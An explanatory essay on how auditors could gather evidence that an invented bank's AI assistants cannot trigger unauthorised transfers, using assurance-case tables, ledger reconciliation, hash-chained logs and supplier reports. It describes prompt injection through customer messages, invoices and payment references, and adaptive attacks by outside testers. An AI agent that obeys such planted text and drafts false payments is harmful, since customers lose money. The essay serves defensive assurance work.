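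Auditors also cannot rely on a baseline indefinitely. *The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks*, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, requires them to retest even an unchanged control at least every third audit. If the control guards against a risk they consider significant, they must test it in the current period. Unauthorised transfers are surely such a risk, so the invented bank should expect some testing every year.

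### Why a model's refusals do not qualify

The payment service is well suited to this approach because its rule is short and sits in one identifiable program, and engineers can compare today's version with last year's. An auditor who reads the code can see that the service treats all wrong account numbers alike, so a test with one shows how it handles the rest.

Nobody can sort a model's inputs in this way. If the payment assistant refuses to draft a £500 payment to a stranger, that is weak evidence that it would refuse the same request in another language, in an invoice, or after 40 friendly messages. Randomness in the model's answers makes this worse, but even a model that always gave the same answer to the same text would receive texts that nobody had tested.

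AUASB's *ASA 315 Appendix 5* (2021) lists among the advantages of IT that it applies predefined rules consistently and makes controls harder to circumvent. A model's refusals have neither advantage, even though the model is software, so they are more like a manual control. An older international standard, reproduced by Chartered Accountants Ireland, warns that auditors cannot assume manual controls are applied consistently, because people can more easily bypass, ignore or override them.

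Checking 25 of the model's refusals, as an auditor might check a clerk's, would be weak evidence that customer messages cannot trigger transfers. Even if all 25 were correct, the failure rate could still be above 10%. The sample would also come from ordinary requests, so it could miss the unusual ones a thief would try.

Baselining fails even if the supplier can show that the model file has not changed, because the model's behaviour also depends on the conversation, saved notes and documents it reads. These inputs are like the interest program's rate table, except that strangers can write in them. An auditor should therefore disregard the model's refusals when deciding whether a transfer can happen without authority. Refusals affect only how many false drafts reach customers.

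### An assurance case for each assistant

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to sub-claims, and each sub-claim to evidence. Engineers write assurance cases for systems such as railways and nuclear plants, where no single test could establish whether the system is safe. For the invented bank, the case should also state in advance what would defeat each sub-claim, so that nobody can explain away an unfavourable result.

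The claim for the read-only assistant is that no customer message can cause a transfer through software alone.

| Row | Sub-claim | Evidence | Who obtains it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The bank has listed all the assistant's tools and identities, and every caller of the payment service | Lists from the live systems, compared with logged calls | Auditor | A logged caller missing from the list, or a credential that two programs share |
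| Permissions | The assistant's credential permits its four tools and no transfer command | Access rules read from the live system, and a solver's result for all possible requests | Auditor's IT specialist | A group or second policy that permits a refund |
| Paths | No software turns the assistant's output into a transfer | A permission graph built from live settings and searched backwards from the payment service | Auditor, with the bank's engineers | A program that reads the assistant's tickets and can request payments |
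| Running version | The code and settings under review are the ones in use | Hashes (short codes that change when a file changes) of the live files and the approved ones | Auditor's IT specialist | A hash that differs, or a change nobody approved |
| Refusals | The payment systems reject the assistant's requests | The hostile stand-in, run in a copy of the live systems | Testers who did not build the assistant | One accepted request |
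| Paired runs | Different messages lead to the same transfers | Two copies of the bank that differ only in the messages | The same testers | A different transfer, or a dummy in place of a real system |
| Reconciliation | No transfer in the period came from the assistant through software | Every transfer traced from the ledger back to its origin | Auditor | A transfer of unknown origin, or one that a program made from an assistant's ticket |

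The table has no row for testing the real model with hostile messages, because the stand-in already makes every request that such messages might provoke. An audit of the payment assistant does need that row. The claim to verify in that audit is the matching rule, with the adjusted versions for standing orders and refunds.

| Row | Sub-claim | Evidence | Who obtains it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
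| Routes | The bank has listed every program and person able to write to the ledger | The ledger's live permissions, including administrators' | Auditor's IT specialist | A maintenance account that nobody listed |
| Proof | The payment service releases a draft only against an unused, matching authorisation | The formal statement, its assumptions and a fresh run of the proof checkers | A specialist the auditor hires | A statement that matches names instead of accounts, or a false assumption |
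| Running version | The bank runs the program that the proof describes | An independent rebuild, compared with the live program | Auditor's IT specialist | Any unexplained difference |
| Keys | Only customers can create authorisations | Records of access to keys, and phone registrations traced to identity checks | Auditor | A phone registered without a proper check |
| Screen | Customers see the true account and amount | Stored screens compared with stored drafts | Internal audit | Model-written text in either field |
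| Refusals | The service rejects unapproved, altered and reused drafts | The hostile stand-in, once per case, with extra runs for simultaneous requests | Testers who did not build the assistant | One payment without a valid approval |
| Hostile messages | Few false drafts reach customers | Adaptive attacks on the current model, with a record of the attackers' time and knowledge | Outside specialists | More false drafts than the bank's limit |
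| Reconciliation | Every transfer in the period had its authorisation | All transfers matched to authorisations | Auditor | An unmatched transfer, or an authorisation used twice |

A bad result in the "hostile messages" row means customers will have to catch more false drafts, and some will miss them, but it does not refute the matching rule.

Who obtains the evidence matters as much as the evidence itself. Under AS 2201, how far auditors can use other people's work depends on those people's competence and objectivity, and auditors can't use work by anyone with low objectivity, however competent. The team that built the assistant should therefore not supply the decisive tests. Internal auditors can do more of the testing, but the external auditor has to do a larger share as the risk rises.

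The auditor should read permissions from the live system because a spreadsheet from the bank may be out of date or incomplete. The auditor should either run the export with a temporary read-only account or watch an administrator run it. Staff should be present during refusal tests, as in the PCAOB's old examples, so that they know immediately if the auditor gains access that should have been refused.

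Auditors need to check the reliability of records they receive second-hand. If a supplier sends the bank a log of the agent's requests and the bank forwards it, someone could have cut or edited the log before it reached the auditor. Amendments to US auditing standards (Federal Register, 2024) make auditors responsible for evaluating the reliability of outside information that a company provides in electronic form.

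### Matching every transfer to an authorisation

Auditors sample a clerk's work because checking all of it would take too long. A computer can compare every transfer with every authorisation, so the invented bank has no reason to sample. The comparison should start from the ledger, because the assistant's log may not include a thief's transfer.

Suppose the ledger shows 1,000,000 transfers in September.

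| How the transfer matches | Number |
|---|---|
| A customer's approval of that one payment | 730,000 |
| A standing order still in force, with the right payee, amount and date | 262,000 |
| An earlier payment, for refunds | 7,960 |
| Nothing | 40 |

The auditor follows up all 40 transfers. In 31 cases, the approval appears to come a second after the transfer because the clocks on two servers were out of sync. The other nine transfers came from a maintenance program. After an outage, an engineer had used it to post waiting drafts directly to the ledger, including nine that customers had not yet approved.

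A month with no unmatched transfers is weaker evidence than it seems. Both the PCAOB and the IAASB state that an absence of errors does not show that a control works, since it may not have been tested. Reconciliation can disprove the bank's claim that customer messages cannot trigger transfers, but support for that claim has to come from the other evidence in the table.

It can also refute the claim only if the records are complete. Stephen T, a fraud specialist who responded to the FSB's consultation as an individual, proposed that records of agents' actions should be attributable to an agent and its principal, tamper-evident, synchronised in time, independently verifiable, and reconcilable between the parties to a transaction. The September example shows why synchronised clocks are needed.

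For payments to other banks, the best check on the ledger comes from outside. The payment network keeps its own record of what the bank sent, so the auditor can get the daily counts and totals directly from the network and compare them with the ledger. Transfers between two customers of the invented bank never reach the network. For those, the auditor can test every account with

closing balance = opening balance + credits − debits.

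If someone has deleted a debit from the log, the log will not match the account balance unless they also changed the balance. Comparing the balances with older backups and with the statements customers received makes such a change harder to hide.

The log can protect itself to some extent. The bank can number the records and compute for each record *rᵢ* a hash that includes the previous one:

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *rᵢ*).

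In a hash-chained log, altering or removing a record changes every later hash. If the bank sends the latest hash to an outside party each evening, even an administrator cannot secretly change earlier records. But the chain cannot reveal events that the software never recorded. To look for missing events, the auditor can make a few payments and forbidden requests without telling the logging team when, then check that all of them appear in the log.

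The authorisations need the same scrutiny, because a thief inside the bank could forge one to match each theft. If the phone and the payment service share a secret key, anyone who can use the service's copy can produce a valid authorisation. A digital signature avoids this because only the phone holds the signing key, and the auditor can verify the signature with a public key, without trusting the payment service.

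### How long the evidence lasts

Most of the evidence stays valid until something changes. The table lists common changes and the rows of evidence that need checking again after each one. It leaves out reconciliation because the bank should run that every day.

| Change | Read-only assistant | Payment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | None, if the assistant still cannot run code or open connections | Hostile messages |
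| New standing instructions (the prompt) | None | Hostile messages |
| New or wider tool | Inventory, permissions, paths, refusals, paired runs | Routes, refusals, hostile messages |
| Memory that lasts between conversations | Paths and paired runs, if another program reads the notes | Hostile messages, and screen if notes can supply a payee |
| New supplier or host for the agent | Inventory, permissions, paths, running version | Routes, keys, running version, hostile messages |
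| New version of the payment service | Running version, refusals, paired runs | Proof, running version, refusals |
| New payment product or refund route | Inventory, paths, refusals, paired runs | Routes, proof, refusals |
| New access to the ledger | Inventory, paths | Routes, and the proof's assumptions |

The first two lines favour controls outside the model. Suppliers may change their models several times a year, and a bank that relied on the model's refusals would have to rebuild its whole case after each change. The invented bank has to repeat only one row for one assistant.

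The bank can apply the table only if it learns about changes, so it should compare hashes of the live and approved settings every night and investigate any difference. Stephen T recommends putting an agent's limits under the same change control as other sensitive settings, because "a boundary that can be silently rewritten is not a boundary". Auditors should also vary the timing of their tests, as AS 2201 advises, so that nobody can reduce a credential's permissions for the audit and restore them afterwards.

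Someone may revoke an agent's credential, or a customer may withdraw an approval, seconds before a payment. No audit can track changes that quickly, so Stephen T proposes checking an agent's credentials and authority at or near the moment it acts. The payment service can run this check on every draft, and the auditor can test whether it does.

### When a supplier runs the agent

Many banks will buy their assistants, and their auditors will need to know what the supplier controls. If the supplier runs the model and the surrounding software but its credential can only create drafts, the bank can treat the entire supplier as hostile, because the payment service refuses unapproved drafts no matter who sends them. If the supplier also writes the confirmation screen or holds the customers' keys, the matching rule depends on the supplier, and the auditor needs evidence from inside that company.

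Such evidence usually comes as a SOC report, in which an independent accountant examines a supplier's controls for all its customers. SOC 1 covers controls that affect the customers' financial reporting. SOC 2 covers security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Either can be a Type 1 report, which assesses the design of the controls on one date, or a Type 2 report, which also tests whether they worked over a period.

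AS 2201 explains how far an auditor of financial reporting can rely on a supplier's report, and the same caution makes sense here. A report without tests is not evidence that the controls operated. If the report does include tests, the auditor still has to check which systems it covers, what the tests found, and which months they cover. If the tests ended in September and the bank's claim runs to December, the auditor has to find out what the supplier changed in between.

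A SOC 2 report may show that the supplier protects its servers and limits its employees' access. It will not normally show whether malicious instructions in an invoice can steer the agent, because the accountant tests the controls the supplier has described. It also does not cover the permissions the bank gave the agent. The report's conclusions often depend on the bank taking certain steps, such as limiting those permissions, so the auditor has to confirm that the bank takes them.

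The report may also leave out the supplier's own suppliers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that many vendors build on another company's AI, and that the bank may have no direct contract with that company or control over it. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, does not supply the missing evidence because, as EthicAI notes, it certifies the management system and does not test whether oversight of a particular model works.

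Contracts can at least ensure that the bank hears about changes. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework covers whether vendors must warn banks before changing how their AI works. The framework also warns that a vendor may add AI features to an old product without the bank noticing the new risks. For the invented bank, notice of a new tool or data source is more useful than notice of a new model, because more rows would have to be checked again.

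### What the auditor can sign

Auditors give reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not certainty. AS 2201 explains that controls cannot offer more because people make mistakes, colleagues collude and managers override the rules. Auditors can also give limited assurance, for which they do less work and report only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. A supervisor receiving a report should check which kind it is.

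The bank's claim that no customer message can cause a transfer has no exceptions, no end date and no list of systems. An auditor can confirm only what the evidence covers, so the conclusion will name the systems and period examined and the assumptions made. A narrower conclusion does not mean the auditor suspects the rest of the claim is false.

The bank and the auditor also have to agree on how serious a failure must be to count. For the transfer claim, one unauthorised payment should be enough. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective despite an occasional deviation, which is reasonable when the deviation is a clerk forgetting a signature. But if software that should refuse every unapproved draft lets one through, somebody has changed it or found another route.

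Suppose the evidence for the read-only assistant is clean in every row, and the bank has separated the ticket queues. Support staff still read the tickets, and some can issue refunds. The auditor accepts a narrower claim and might write:

> In our opinion, from 1 April to 30 September 2026, the bank's controls prevented the read-only assistant from causing a transfer through the systems listed in the annex, whatever text the assistant received or produced. We obtained reasonable assurance. Our opinion does not cover decisions that staff make after reading the assistant's tickets, or flaws in the listed systems that nobody had discovered by 30 September.

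The exclusion of staff decisions matters most to readers. The auditor can remove it only if the bank ensures that no refund can depend on the assistant's tickets.

The payment assistant looks better at first. The proof is valid, the payment service refused every forbidden request, and specialists failed to get a false draft past the model in three weeks. But the reconciliation found the nine transfers from the maintenance program. That program can write to the ledger directly, which contradicts an assumption of the proof. The auditor refuses to confirm the claim:

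> In our opinion, from 1 April to 30 September 2026, the bank's controls did not ensure that customers had authorised every transfer. A maintenance program could write to the ledger without going through the payment service. In September it made nine transfers that the customers had not authorised.

Under AS 2201, the severity of a weakness depends on what could reasonably go wrong and how large the error could be, not on whether an error has happened. The bank may point out that all nine customers wanted their payments and nobody lost money, but that doesn't make the weakness less severe, because the same program could have posted 9,000 false drafts. The bank can remove the program's access, and the auditor can test again once the new arrangement has run long enough to provide evidence.

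If the bank had instead lost 11 days of logs and the auditor had no other way to check those days, the auditor would have no basis for either conclusion. The auditor would then decline to give an opinion, which auditors call a disclaimer. A bank should not present a disclaimer as a pass with reservations.

### Cost and skills

The work required for the read-only assistant is modest enough for a customer-service tool. The case needs no proof about the payment service's code and no specialists to attack the model, and a solver can repeat the permission check in seconds. Much of the work comes in the first year, when the bank has to find out which programs can reach its ledger, which it needs to know even if it doesn't use an AI agent.

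The payment assistant costs more, mainly because of the proof and the adaptive attacks. Many small banks buy their payment software, and those using the same standard product can share the cost of one proof, provided each bank confirms that it runs the same version with suitable settings. AS 2201 notes that baselining works especially well for purchased software that the customer cannot modify. A bank that still finds the evidence too expensive can keep the read-only assistant and let customers set up payments in the app.

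The shortage of skilled people is a harder problem. EthicAI, which sells AI assessments, told the FSB that few people can choose the right tests for a specific deployment and judge whether the evidence is sufficient. But most rows in the two tables call for skills that IT auditors already have, such as reading access rules, comparing files and matching records, and nobody has to explain how the model works. In its bulletin, the AUASB expects audit teams to bring in specialists as systems become more complex, and makes the lead auditor responsible for the whole team's competence. For the proof, a specialist can rerun the checkers while the auditor compares the formal statement with the bank's promise and tests its assumptions.

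Auditors are unlikely to get detailed rules for agents soon. On 5 August 2026, the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to three standards, including those on audit evidence and on responding to risks. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) favours general principles over rules for particular technologies and is open for comment until 15 December. The IAASB is targeting the fourth quarter of 2027 for the final versions, according to its *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026).

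Auditors can use their own AI agents to draft test cases or search code for forgotten routes, because people can check what the agents find. They should use ordinary software rather than an agent to match records when checking the logs for improper transfers. The logs contain payment references written by strangers, and a reference that misled the bank's agent may also mislead the auditor's, especially if both run on the same model.
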